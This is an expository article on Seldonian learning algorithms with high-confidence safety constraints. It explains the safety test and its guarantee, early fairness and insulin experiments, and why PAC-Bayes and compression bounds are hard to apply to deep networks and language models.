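# High-confidence constraints for deep neural networks: why statistical safety tests are hard to apply to large models

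## How do learning algorithms with high-confidence constraints work?

A high-confidence constraint is a safety requirement that a machine learning algorithm must satisfy with a probability fixed beforehand. Whoever trains the model sets a limit on some unwanted behaviour, for instance that at most 10% of a chatbot's answers may be harmful, and decides how often the training procedure may return a model that exceeds it. The procedure returns either a model that has passed a statistical test of the limit or no model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues described this approach in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) and, with two more co-authors, published it in *Science* as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019).

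Thomas's group at the University of Massachusetts (UMass) calls such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Asimov's Laws of Robotics forbid harm absolutely, but Seldon lives in a universe where those laws have failed to control machines, and he works with probabilities instead. A learning algorithm can also offer only probabilistic guarantees. In *AI Safety*, an introduction for general readers, the group argues that an algorithm learns from a finite sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance, so it could never act if it had to be certain.

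The original experiments used models with no more than about ten adjustable parameters under constraint, whereas large neural networks have billions of parameters. How much of the guarantee still holds at that size depends on details of the method, so this section explains the simple case step by step.

A model here is a function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A straight line y = θ₁x + θ₂ has two of them. Training means choosing θ using data. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each parameter would affect a score of the model's performance, moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. The statistics below assume that the data points are independent and identically distributed, which means that they all come from the same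 source and none affects another, like throws of one die. A confidence bound is a limit, computed from such a sample, on a quantity that nobody can observe directly. A 95% upper bound on the die's chance of showing a six is at or above the true chance for at least 95% of the samples that the throws could produce.

### The Seldonian problem

Ordinary machine learning algorithms search for the θ that maximises an objective function, such as accuracy. To discourage some behaviour, engineers often subtract a penalty from the objective, equal to λ times the amount of that behaviour. Thomas and colleagues object that the user cannot know in advance how much safety a given λ will provide, because the right value depends on the data. Whatever the value of λ, a small or unlucky sample can also make an unsafe model appear safe.

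Their own formulation starts from two things that a user can state. A behavioural constraint is a requirement g(θ) ≤ 0, where g measures the undesirable behaviour of the model with parameters θ. For a limit of 10% on violations, g(θ) is the model's true violation rate minus 0.10. The failure probability δ is the largest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the constraint. Write D for the data, which are random, and a(D) for whatever the algorithm a returns when it runs on D. The designer's problem is then:

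maximise f(a) over algorithms a, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f measures how useful the algorithm is. Any algorithm that meets the constraint counts as Seldonian, even if it is far from the best possible. If the user has several constraints, each gets its own g and δ.

The search runs over algorithms because a single model either breaks the limit or does not, so a probability of breaking it only makes sense for the algorithm that produces the model. A different sample would have led to a different model, and δ limits the share of samples on which the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit. In "at most 10% harmful answers, with δ = 0.05", 10% is therefore a share of one model's answers, while 5% is a share of training runs.

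The user only has to supply a measurement whose average over the whole population equals g, without knowing the value of g for any model. For example, the user can score each harmful answer 1 and each harmless answer 0, then subtract 0.10 from each score.

### The standard algorithm

Many procedures could satisfy this definition, and the group warns in UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial, against taking any one of them for *the* Seldonian algorithm. The simple version there has nonetheless become the standard example:

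1. Split the data into two disjoint parts, the candidate data and the safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one model, θc. This stage is candidate selection.
3. Use the safety data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g(θc), that is, a number that exceeds the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the safety test.
4. If the bound is at most zero, return θc. Otherwise return No Solution Found (NSF).

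All the learning happens in candidate selection, which can use any optimiser. Thomas and colleagues used gradient descent. Their regression algorithms used 20% of the data for this stage and the other 80% for the safety test. Choosing the most accurate model would waste many runs, because that model may well fail the test. Candidate selection therefore also uses the candidate data to predict the test's result, and considers only models predicted to pass. These predictions tend to be too optimistic, so the tutorial doubles the width of the interval at this stage. This adjustment is called inflation, and the tutorial describes it as a hack.

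For the safety test, suppose that the m safety points give m measurements of g, with sample mean μ̂ and sample standard deviation σ̂. The upper bound is

U = μ̂ + (σ̂ / √m) × t

where t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For δ = 0.05 and a large sample, t is about 1.65. The second term is an allowance for luck. It grows with the scatter of the measurements and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data.

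This formula is exact only if the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this approximately true for large samples, but the error can still be substantial. Thomas and colleagues distinguish algorithms whose guarantees rely on this kind of approximation by calling them quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality and some other bounds avoid the normality assumption, but they need more data.

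### Why the guarantee holds

The algorithm can fail, meaning that it returns a model that breaks the constraint, only when the upper bound U is wrong. Suppose it returns a model θc that breaks the constraint, so g(θc) > 0. Since the algorithm returned θc, the safety test must have produced U ≤ 0. Therefore U ≤ 0 < g(θc), so U is not an upper bound on g(θc).

How often is the bound wrong? Hold the candidate data fixed, along with any random numbers that went into training. Then θc is one fixed model. The safety data are independent of the candidate data, so holding the candidate data fixed does not change how the safety data behave, and for one fixed model a valid bound is wrong with probability at most δ. This is true whatever the candidate data happened to be. Averaging over all the possibilities therefore gives at most δ again:

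Pr(the algorithm returns a model with g > 0) ≤ Pr(U < g(θc)) ≤ δ

The proof requires only that the bound be valid for a fixed model and that the safety data be independent of the model under test. If both conditions hold, the guarantee applies whether the candidate θc comes from a good optimiser, a broken one, or a person setting the parameters by hand. A poor choice of θc only makes NSF more likely.

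The second condition is easy to break. Leakage is any influence of the safety data on the model that the algorithm tests or on the decision to test it. The simplest case is testing many models on the same safety data and keeping one that passes. With δ = 0.05, each unsafe model has up to a 5% chance of passing, and these chances can add up. With twenty unsafe models, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 20 × 0.05 = 1.

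δ bounds the probability that a run of the algorithm returns an unsafe model. It can be misread as a bound on the probability that a returned model is unsafe. Suppose δ is 0.05 and candidate selection always proposes a model slightly over the limit. The algorithm then returns a model in at most 5% of runs, as guaranteed, but every model it returns breaks the constraint.

### An example with numbers

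Take a limit of 10% on the violation rate and δ = 0.05. Candidate selection has proposed a model, and the safety data contain 1,000 points, on 80 of which the model violates the rule. The observed rate is 0.08. Each point scores 0 or 1, so the sample standard deviation is about 0.2714, and t for 999 degrees of freedom is 1.646. The bound on the violation rate is

0.08 + 1.646 × 0.2714 / √1000 ≈ 0.094

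or 9.4%. Subtracting the limit of 10% gives a bound on g of about −0.006, which is below zero, so the model passes.

The model passes by a small margin. It would still pass with 85 violations but would fail with 86. The result depends on the sample size as well as the violation rate. Eight violations in 100 points are also 8%, but the bound is then about 12.5% and the algorithm returns NSF. The algorithm can also reject a model that satisfies the constraint. A model with a true violation rate of 8% would produce more than 85 violations in 1,000 points, and so be rejected, about a quarter of the time.

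The test is most likely to wrongly pass a model whose true rate is just above 10%. Such a model should pass in at most 5% of runs, but the binomial distribution gives about 6%, because the count of violations is only approximately normal. This kind of error is what "quasi" refers to, and here it is small. A model further over the limit, with a true rate of 12%, would pass in fewer than one run in a thousand.

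### No Solution Found

NSF counts as safe by definition. The output a(D) must satisfy g(a(D)) ≤ 0 with high probability, so the designer adds NSF to the set of possible outputs and sets g(NSF) to a value of at most zero. (This inequality is reversed in the 2017 preprint, evidently by mistake, since Thomas and colleagues go on to say that an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian.) The definition makes sense where refusing to return a model changes nothing. A hospital that gets NSF keeps its current dosing rule, and a bank keeps its current scoring formula. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework suits such cases best. If a decision must be made and there is no existing system to fall back on, NSF is not really an option, and the framework may not apply.

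An algorithm that always returns NSF (No Solution Found) has a failure probability of zero, but it is useless. The constraint alone doesn't distinguish it from a good algorithm, so the objective f should give it a very low score. A Seldonian algorithm's safety and usefulness therefore need to be assessed separately, and a report that it "never violated the constraint" means little unless we know how often it returned a model.

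An algorithm usually returns NSF because it has too little data, but it can also do so because the user has set constraints that no model can satisfy. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that must predict the same average aptitude for two groups and make the same average error for both. If the groups' true averages differ, no model can do both, so NSF is the correct output no matter how much data the algorithm has.

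### The first experiments

The clearest test of the guarantee in the 2017 preprint uses synthetic data. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants from two groups, each with a number for résumé quality and a number for true aptitude, and fitted a straight line to predict aptitude from résumé quality. Ordinary least squares favoured one group over the other by 0.67 on average, on a scale of roughly −3 to 3, without access to group membership. The constraint limited this gap to 0.1, with δ = 0.05. Because the data were synthetic, the researchers knew the true gap of every line. They ran 2,000 trials. The version with Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed around 500,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials. The version with the t bound needed about 1,500, and its failure rate stayed below 5%. These results are good evidence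 that the guarantee holds for a model with two parameters and well-behaved data.

A test on real data used 43,303 Brazilian students. The models predicted each student's grade point average over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The constrained model was linear, with one weight per exam. Its average prediction errors for men and women could differ by at most 0.05 grade points, again with δ = 0.05. It was compared with three standard methods: least squares, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and a neural network with ten neurons in its hidden layer. All three predicted too high for men and too low for women, with gaps of 0.28, 0.27 and 0.27 points. The constrained model had a gap of 0.03 in the other direction, and its squared error was slightly higher. A linear model with an ordinary penalty had a gap of 0.26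 or 0.04 depending on λ, which supports the complaint about tuning.

The constrained algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs of a leave-one-out procedure, in which the researchers remove one student, train on all the others, predict the missing grade and move on to the next student. Any two training sets therefore share all but one of their students, so the runs are closer to one experiment repeated than to 43,303 separate trials. They show that the method can find a fair and usable model on real data, but they can't be used to measure how often it fails.

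For the *Science* paper, the group also trained a classifier to predict whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Users could enter a definition as an inequality, such as a limit of 0.1 on the difference between the false negative rates for men and women. UMass reports that every competing method, including two designed for fairness, was very unfair under at least one of the five definitions.

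The insulin experiment moves from prediction to decisions. People with type 1 diabetes often compute their dose before a meal with a simple formula:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + meal size / CR

A doctor sets the constants CF and CR for each patient, starting with an educated guess. Too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, dangerously low blood sugar, and severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality. Thomas and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the range from which each day's constants came, under the constraint that hypoglycaemia must not become more common than it was under the doctor's initial range. They tested this on one simulated adult, in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

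The researchers fixed 27 candidate ranges beforehand and tested all of them on the same logged days instead of splitting the data. Without a correction, this would be leakage. They therefore divided δ among the 27 candidates and the doctor's baseline, so that each bound could be wrong with probability at most 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018. These probabilities add up to 0.05, so all the bounds hold at once with probability at least 95%. A bound that covers every model the procedure could choose is called a uniform bound, and with only 27 candidates, the correction loosens the individual bounds modestly.

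Over 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never returned a range that made hypoglycaemia more prevalent. The same algorithm without the constraint often did, and it needed roughly 75 days of data before it was harmless in 95% of trials. The constrained version began to return new settings frequently at 100 to 150 days and almost always returned them at 180, so the guarantee added a month or two of waiting. Zero failures in 200 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well below the 5% allowed. An auxiliary model of the patient helped by reducing the noise in the estimates. Without it, the algorithm sometimes returned a worse range, though still in well under 5% of trials. The experiment used one simulated patient, which is enough to show that the method can work. Thomas and colleagues claim no more than that, and Stanford News (2019) noted that the group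 was not ready to try the algorithm on real people.

The preprint's grade and insulin experiments did not apply the safety test to any neural network. They included one network, with ten hidden neurons, but only as an unconstrained baseline. However, the proof does not involve the number of parameters. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, accordingly provides software that applies the same data split and safety test to any parametric model, including linear regressions and deep networks.

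## Does the guarantee weaken as the network grows?

The guarantee does not weaken as the network grows, as long as the safety test uses data that had no part in training. The bound on a single finished model depends on the number of safety points and on δ, not on the number of parameters. A bound computed from the training data has to cover every model that training could have produced, and in its simplest form it becomes useless at around a thousand parameters. Confusing the two bounds can make high-confidence constraints seem impossible for deep learning.

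### One inequality, two bounds

Both bounds follow from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that each measurement lies between 0 and 1, as a 0-or-1 score for violations does. Write R for the model's true violation rate and R̂ for the rate observed on m independent points. For a model chosen without looking at those points, the inequality is

Pr(R > R̂ + ε) ≤ exp(−2mε²)

The left-hand side is the probability of a lucky sample, on which the model looks better than it is by more than ε. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the held-out bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

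R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

The inequality uses only a list of m scores, so the margin is the same whether the model that produced them is a straight line or a network with a trillion parameters. With 11,850 safety points and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996 / 23,700), or about 0.011. If the model breaks the rule on 8% of the points, its true violation rate is at most about 9.1%, with 95% confidence. Sharper inequalities shrink the margin further.

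Now suppose that the same 11,850 points also trained the model. Training kept a model that did well on exactly these points, so it may have picked one for which the sample was lucky. The remedy is the one that Thomas and colleagues used in the insulin experiment: divide δ among all the models that training could have returned. This step is known as the union bound. With N models, each gets δ/N, and the uniform bound is

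R ≤ R̂ + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ), for all N models at once

The margin depends on the logarithm of N, so choosing among a modest number of candidates raises it only a little. With 27 candidates, as in the insulin experiment, it rises from 0.011 to 0.016.

A network has far more possible parameter settings to choose from. If a computer stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, p parameters have 2^(32p) possible settings, and ln N is about 22.2 × p. For a straight line with two parameters, the margin is about 0.045, which is still usable. The margin reaches 1 at roughly 1,070 parameters, and from there on the bound is vacuous because no violation rate can exceed 1. For a network with 147,682 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, the margin is about 11.8, so the bound only limits the violation rate to the observed rate plus 1,180%. Reducing the margin back to 0.011 would take about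 13 billion data points.

Counting every setting is crude, since many settings compute the same function and gradient descent will never reach most of them. Classical learning theory uses a more careful count, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, list the best known upper limits on this dimension for their networks. The limits run from 26 million to 187 million, far more than the 55,000 training images, so they don't help here.

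A large network can fit its training data exactly, which makes candidate selection a poor predictor of the held-out test's result. The algorithm may therefore return NSF more often, but the guarantee still holds.

### Why certify with the training data?

Data points held out for a test cannot be used to train the model. A line with two parameters can be fitted with little data, which leaves most of it for the test, but a network may need more of the data for training. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) argue for what they call self-certified learning, in which every example is used both to train the network and to certify it.

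A valid uniform bound would fit the Seldonian definition without a data split. The algorithm would train on all the data, compute the bound for the resulting model, and return that model only if the bound met the limit. The guarantee would be as sound as with a split, because a uniform bound covers every model that training could return. But with a margin of 11.8, the algorithm would always return NSF. Research on these bounds has largely been an effort to replace ln N with something smaller.

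### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound gave every model the same share of δ. Nothing requires equal shares. One can choose a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, known as the prior, and give each model h the share δ × P(h). The shares still add up to at most δ, and the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

The prior is a guess about which models training will return. The margin is small when the guess is good. If the guess is poor, the bound still holds but is loose.

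PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for probably approximately correct) extend this idea to randomised networks. Training returns a distribution Q over weights instead of one setting, and the network draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. The complexity term is then KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P. One standard version, due to the theorist David McAllester, is

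average of R over Q ≤ average of R̂ over Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) )

Randomness helps because a network usually works about as well after small changes to its weights, so we don't need to specify each weight to 32 bits of precision. Q can therefore be broad, which increases its overlap with the prior and reduces the divergence.

Dziugaite and Roy used this to obtain what they believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The task was to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They first trained each network normally until it made almost no errors on its training images. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, which do not depend on the data. Q was a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a separate variance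 for each weight. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the weights and variances to trade training error against divergence.

For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, whereas the corresponding ln N in the union bound would be about 10.4 million. The PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate was 16.1%, while the randomised network got about 3.4% of the test images wrong and the original network 1.8%. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, loosening slowly with size. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, which nobody can predict. The divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound to more than 100%, as it should. Their bounds from held-out data were around 3%, so the bounds from training data were at least five times as large.

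Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues narrowed the gap by using tighter inequalities and a prior learned from data. They trained an ordinary network on one part of the training set, centred the prior on that network, and computed the bound from the rest. The results below are for networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had 15 layers and about 13 million parameters.

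| Task and prior | Certified error | Test error | Test error of the network at the prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random starting weights | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, learned from part of the data | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, learned from 70% of the data | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

The certificates in the last two rows are close to the test error because the network at the centre of the learned prior was already about as good as the final one, as the last column shows. Nearly all the learning had taken place before the bound was applied, so the remaining images served mostly as a held-out test.

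Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) make this objection precise in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. When Q stays at the centre of a learned prior, the PAC-Bayes bound becomes a variant of the held-out Hoeffding bound. They also computed the plain Hoeffding bound for the prior's network alone, and it was competitive with or better than published PAC-Bayes bounds that used learned priors. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025), which tries to advance the method, also reports that on CIFAR-10 the method amounts to a train-test split with added complexity. The tight certificates therefore depend on the data split that self-certified learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

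### Compression bounds

A prior can also come from a compression scheme fixed in advance. A model that compresses to b bits gets the prior probability 2^(−b). These probabilities add up to at most 1 if no compressed file is the beginning of another. The complexity term ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69 × b, so it depends on the size of the compressed file rather than the number of parameters.

With 11,850 points and δ = 0.05, the file can be no larger than about 340 bits, or 42 bytes, for a margin of 0.1. The uncompressed weights of the network with 147,682 parameters take up 590,728 bytes.

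With more training data, a larger file can still give a meaningful bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the idea to networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and obtained an error bound of 96.5%. According to the paper, its bounds are far from tight, and an estimated tenfold reduction in file size would make them tight.

Lotfi and colleagues went after smaller files by changing how the network trains. They fixed the random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix M, and trained only a short vector w in the formula

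θ = θ₀ + Mw

A short random seed reproduces θ₀ and M, so the file needs to contain little more than w. Rounding the entries of w to a few levels and giving the most frequent levels the shortest codes made the file smaller. A digit classifier shrank to 0.38 kilobytes, with an error bound of 11.6% on the full ten-digit task. The bound was 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and about 94% on ImageNet. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%, because the file only had to store the change from that network.

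These bounds certify the compressed network, which is usually worse than the original. *Position* (2025), whose full title calls many such measures "fragile", argues that a bound of this kind mainly measures the quality of the compression scheme. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a bound on the compressed network can be extended to the uncompressed one. This is a serious problem for explaining why deep learning works, but less so for someone who wants a certificate, since they can deploy the compressed network and accept its higher error.

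### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its loss on a token is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) calculated upper bounds on the loss of language models. The loss normally has no upper limit, because a model can give the true token a probability close to zero, so they capped it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. Tokens in a document also depend on one another, so they counted each document as a single data point. A heavily compressed GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a bound of 12.12 bits and a validation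 loss of 10.53, but it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 of the same size had a validation loss of only 4.35, but its bound was 70.76, which is too high to be useful.

The difference was not due to network size. The same procedure gave bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits for compressed models with 354 million to 849 million parameters, slightly better than the bound for the smallest model.

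A training set contains many more tokens than documents, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. Given the text so far, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value averages zero. The running total of these differences is a martingale, and a relative of Hoeffding's inequality holds for martingales without requiring independence. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding each weight to about two bits compressed the models enough to bring the bound below the loss from uniform guessing, and the models still wrote good text. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, the bound on the loss was 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion parameters and 6.39 with 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for uniform guessing. The bounds on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong were 47.5%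 and 58.3%, respectively.

The larger model has the worse guarantee here, even though it predicts better on the data. The formula gives a wider margin when the weights take more bits. At two bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take 140 billion bits, which with 1.2 trillion tokens gives a margin of about 0.20 on an error rate. For 7 billion parameters, the margin is about 0.06.

The bound also covers only contexts already in the data. It limits the average loss if new next tokens were drawn for those contexts. Lotfi and colleagues point out that designing antibodies by changing known sequences fits this setting, since the known sequences are the contexts. Most prompts a chatbot receives have never been written before, so the bound does not cover them.

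*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) considers models whose training text grows in proportion to their parameters. In larger models, the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the weights degrades performance less. The paper's bound takes the variance of the loss into account and becomes tighter with scale. A bound computed from training data therefore need not weaken as the network grows, if the data grow too.

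### Can uniform bounds work for deep networks at all?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that for some problems no refinement of the uniform approach will succeed. Uniform convergence means that the observed and true error rates are close for every model in a set at once. A smaller set gives a tighter bound, so they use the most favorable set, which contains only the classifiers that gradient descent actually returns, all with true error below some small ε. They then construct problems, for linear classifiers and neural networks, in which the uniform bound on this set still exceeds 1 − ε.

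A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Each input has a clean signal and thousands of coordinates of random noise. Gradient descent learns the signal but also memorises the noise in the training examples, which does no harm on new examples because their noise is unrelated. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a new set that is just as typical a sample, but on it the memorised noise pushes every answer in the wrong direction. If this outweighs the signal, the classifier gets every example in the new set wrong, although its true error is below ε. A bound that covers every such classifier on every typical sample must allow for this gap between sample error and true error.

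Uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent runs with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, as Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), notes. The examples where it fails don't contradict the classical theorem that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain the success of one algorithm on one distribution. The compression results don't refute Nagarajan and Kolter either, since they concern networks deliberately made simple, on highly structured data.

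The argument also needs care when applied to safety because it concerns two-sided bounds, which limit both how much better and how much worse a model can look than it is. A safety test only has to guard against models that look better than they are. In the example with reversed noise, the classifier looks far worse than it is, which would only make a safety test return NSF. No classifier in the set can look better than it is by more than ε, because its true error is below ε. One-sided bounds therefore remain possible, but this reasoning doesn't provide one, because the user of a safety test doesn't know the true error. The held-out bound avoids the problem because it concerns one classifier and a sample not used to train it.

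### Could these bounds enforce a behavioural constraint?

Mathematically, the bounds can cover harm. Lotfi and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the bounds apply to any score with a fixed range, and a score of 1 for harmful output and 0 for harmless output meets that condition. The published numbers, however, are about average prediction error, and a low prediction error is little evidence that a model is harmless. The versions of LLaMA2 tuned for conversation had worse bounds than the original models because the tuning made them worse at predicting ordinary text, which is not a reason to think they behave worse.

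A certificate for a randomised network limits the average violation rate over all the weights the network might draw. If that average is 5%, as many as half of the draws could have a violation rate of 10%. The guarantee applies to a system that draws new weights for each answer, but not to a single network taken from the distribution.

The largest obstacle is the supply of data. The language-model bounds work because the next token in the text serves as the label for each prediction. For a constraint on harmful answers, a person or another model must judge each answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bits each, a margin of 0.1 on the rate of harmful answers would require about 485 billion judged answers.

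Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with a smaller set of examples, can reduce this number. If the judged answers had no influence on the original model, the prior can be centered on that model, as it was when Lotfi and colleagues moved from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, and only the adjustment has to fit in the compressed file. With 100,000 judged answers, δ = 0.05 and a margin of 0.05, the adjustment could take up about 90 bytes. A sharper inequality would allow about 900 bytes for a model with no observed violations. LoRA, a common method for making small adjustments, still trains about 17.5 million numbers when applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Using the same 100,000 answers as a held-out test would give a margin of about 0.004, whatever the size of the adjustment.

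## How tight can a bound from held-out data be?

The choice of bound can determine whether a model passes the safety test. In the earlier example, a model broke the rule on 80 of 1,000 safety points, and the limit was 10%. Student's t gave an upper bound of 9.4%, so the model passed. Hoeffding's inequality gives 11.9% on the same data, so the algorithm would return NSF. The two bounds differ in what they assume about the scores and in how much information they use from the sample.

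### Five bounds on the same sample

Hoeffding's inequality, used above for scores between 0 and 1, also covers scores between any two known numbers, a and b:

U = μ̂ + (b − a) × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For 0-or-1 scores with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. The formula doesn't account for the variance of the scores, so the margin has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half of the answers break the rule and the variance is 0.25. At a violation rate of 8%, the variance is only 0.074, so the margin is wider than necessary.

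Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use the variance of the sample instead of the worst case. For scores between 0 and 1, their bound is

U = μ̂ + √( 2σ̂² ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

It builds on Bennett's inequality, an older bound that requires the true variance. Maurer and Pontil prove that the true variance is unlikely to be much larger than the sample variance, and they divide δ between this statement and Bennett's, which is why the formula contains 2/δ. The middle term is small when the scores vary little. The last term accounts for the risk that the sample has missed rare high scores, and it shrinks quickly, in proportion to 1/m. In the example the two terms are 2.3 and 0.9 percentage points, so the bound is 11.2% and the model fails. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*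 (2025), having to estimate the variance loosens the bound relatively little. With 1,000 points the effect is still noticeable, since Bennett's inequality would give 10.2% if the true variance were 0.0736.

The t bound has the smallest margin, 1.4 percentage points, because it relies on the normal approximation. For 0-or-1 scores the approximation is unnecessary. The number of violations in m independent points follows a binomial distribution, whose probabilities a computer can calculate directly. The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate p at which a count as low as the observed count k would have probability δ:

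Pr( Binomial(m, p) ≤ k ) = δ

For 80 violations in 1,000 points, p is 9.6%, so the model passes. The exact test, which is Seldonian, passes models with up to 84 violations, one fewer than the quasi-Seldonian t test. A model with a true violation rate of 10% therefore passes in 4.9% of runs instead of about 6%.

The fifth bound comes from gambling. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test a proposed mean by betting against it, one data point at a time. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After t points with scores X₁, …, X_t, the wealth in the game against the proposed mean m₀ is

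K_t = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m₀)) × … × (1 + λ_t(X_t − m₀))

The number λ_i is the size of the i-th bet, and the gambler must choose it before seeing X_i. If the true mean is m₀, every bet is fair, so the expected wealth stays at 1, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If the wealth does reach 1/δ, the gambler can reject m₀. The bound is the lowest value above which every proposed mean has been rejected.

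For the 10% limit, suppose the candidate data suggested a violation rate of about 8%. A suitable bet is then λ = −2/9 on every point, which multiplies the wealth by 0.8 for each violation and by about 1.022 for each harmless answer. At a true rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.022 = 1, as a fair game requires. After 80 violations and 920 harmless answers, the wealth is 10.7, below the 20 needed to reject the 10% rate, so the model fails. Setting the bet in the same way for other proposed rates gives an upper bound of 10.3%. Other betting rules would give somewhat different numbers.

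The table shows what each of the five bounds gives for the example, and how often each would pass a model with a true violation rate of 8%.

| Bound | Requirement on the scores | Upper bound for 80 in 1,000 | Most violations that still pass | Chance that a model with a true rate of 8% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | Sample mean close to normal | 9.4% | 85 | 74% |
| Exact binomial | Only 0 or 1 | 9.6% | 84 | 70% |
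| Betting, with the fixed bet above | Between 0 and 1 | 10.3% | 77 | 39% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Between 0 and 1 | 11.2% | 69 | 11% |
| Hoeffding | Between 0 and 1 | 11.9% | 61 | 1% |

An algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality would almost never return this acceptable model. If the observed rate stayed at 8% with more data, the model would pass with about 3,750 points under Hoeffding's inequality and about 2,130 under empirical Bernstein. The advantage of empirical Bernstein grows when violations are rare. For 100 violations in 10,000 points, its upper bound on the violation rate is 1.4%, compared with 2.2% for Hoeffding.

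If every score is 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound is the natural choice because it has a full guarantee and is almost as tight as the t bound. Betting is more useful for graded scores, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting intervals were much tighter than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein intervals. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of the betting method, which suggests why better bets can improve on them. Betting also remains valid if the user checks the wealth after every point and stops as soon as it reaches 20. The other four bounds require the sample size to be fixed in advance.

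### What if the scores have no upper limit?

A classifier's probability lies between 0 and 1, and so does a yes-or-no judgment of an answer. But a language model's loss on a token can be arbitrarily large, and so can the raw score from a cost model, a trained network that rates how harmful an answer is. Without an upper limit b, the Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting methods give no finite bound.

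A better inequality cannot avoid this difficulty entirely. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) points out that a useful upper bound on a mean always requires some assumption about the distribution, such as a finite variance or a known range. The range has to come from outside the safety data, because the next score could be higher than any in the sample.

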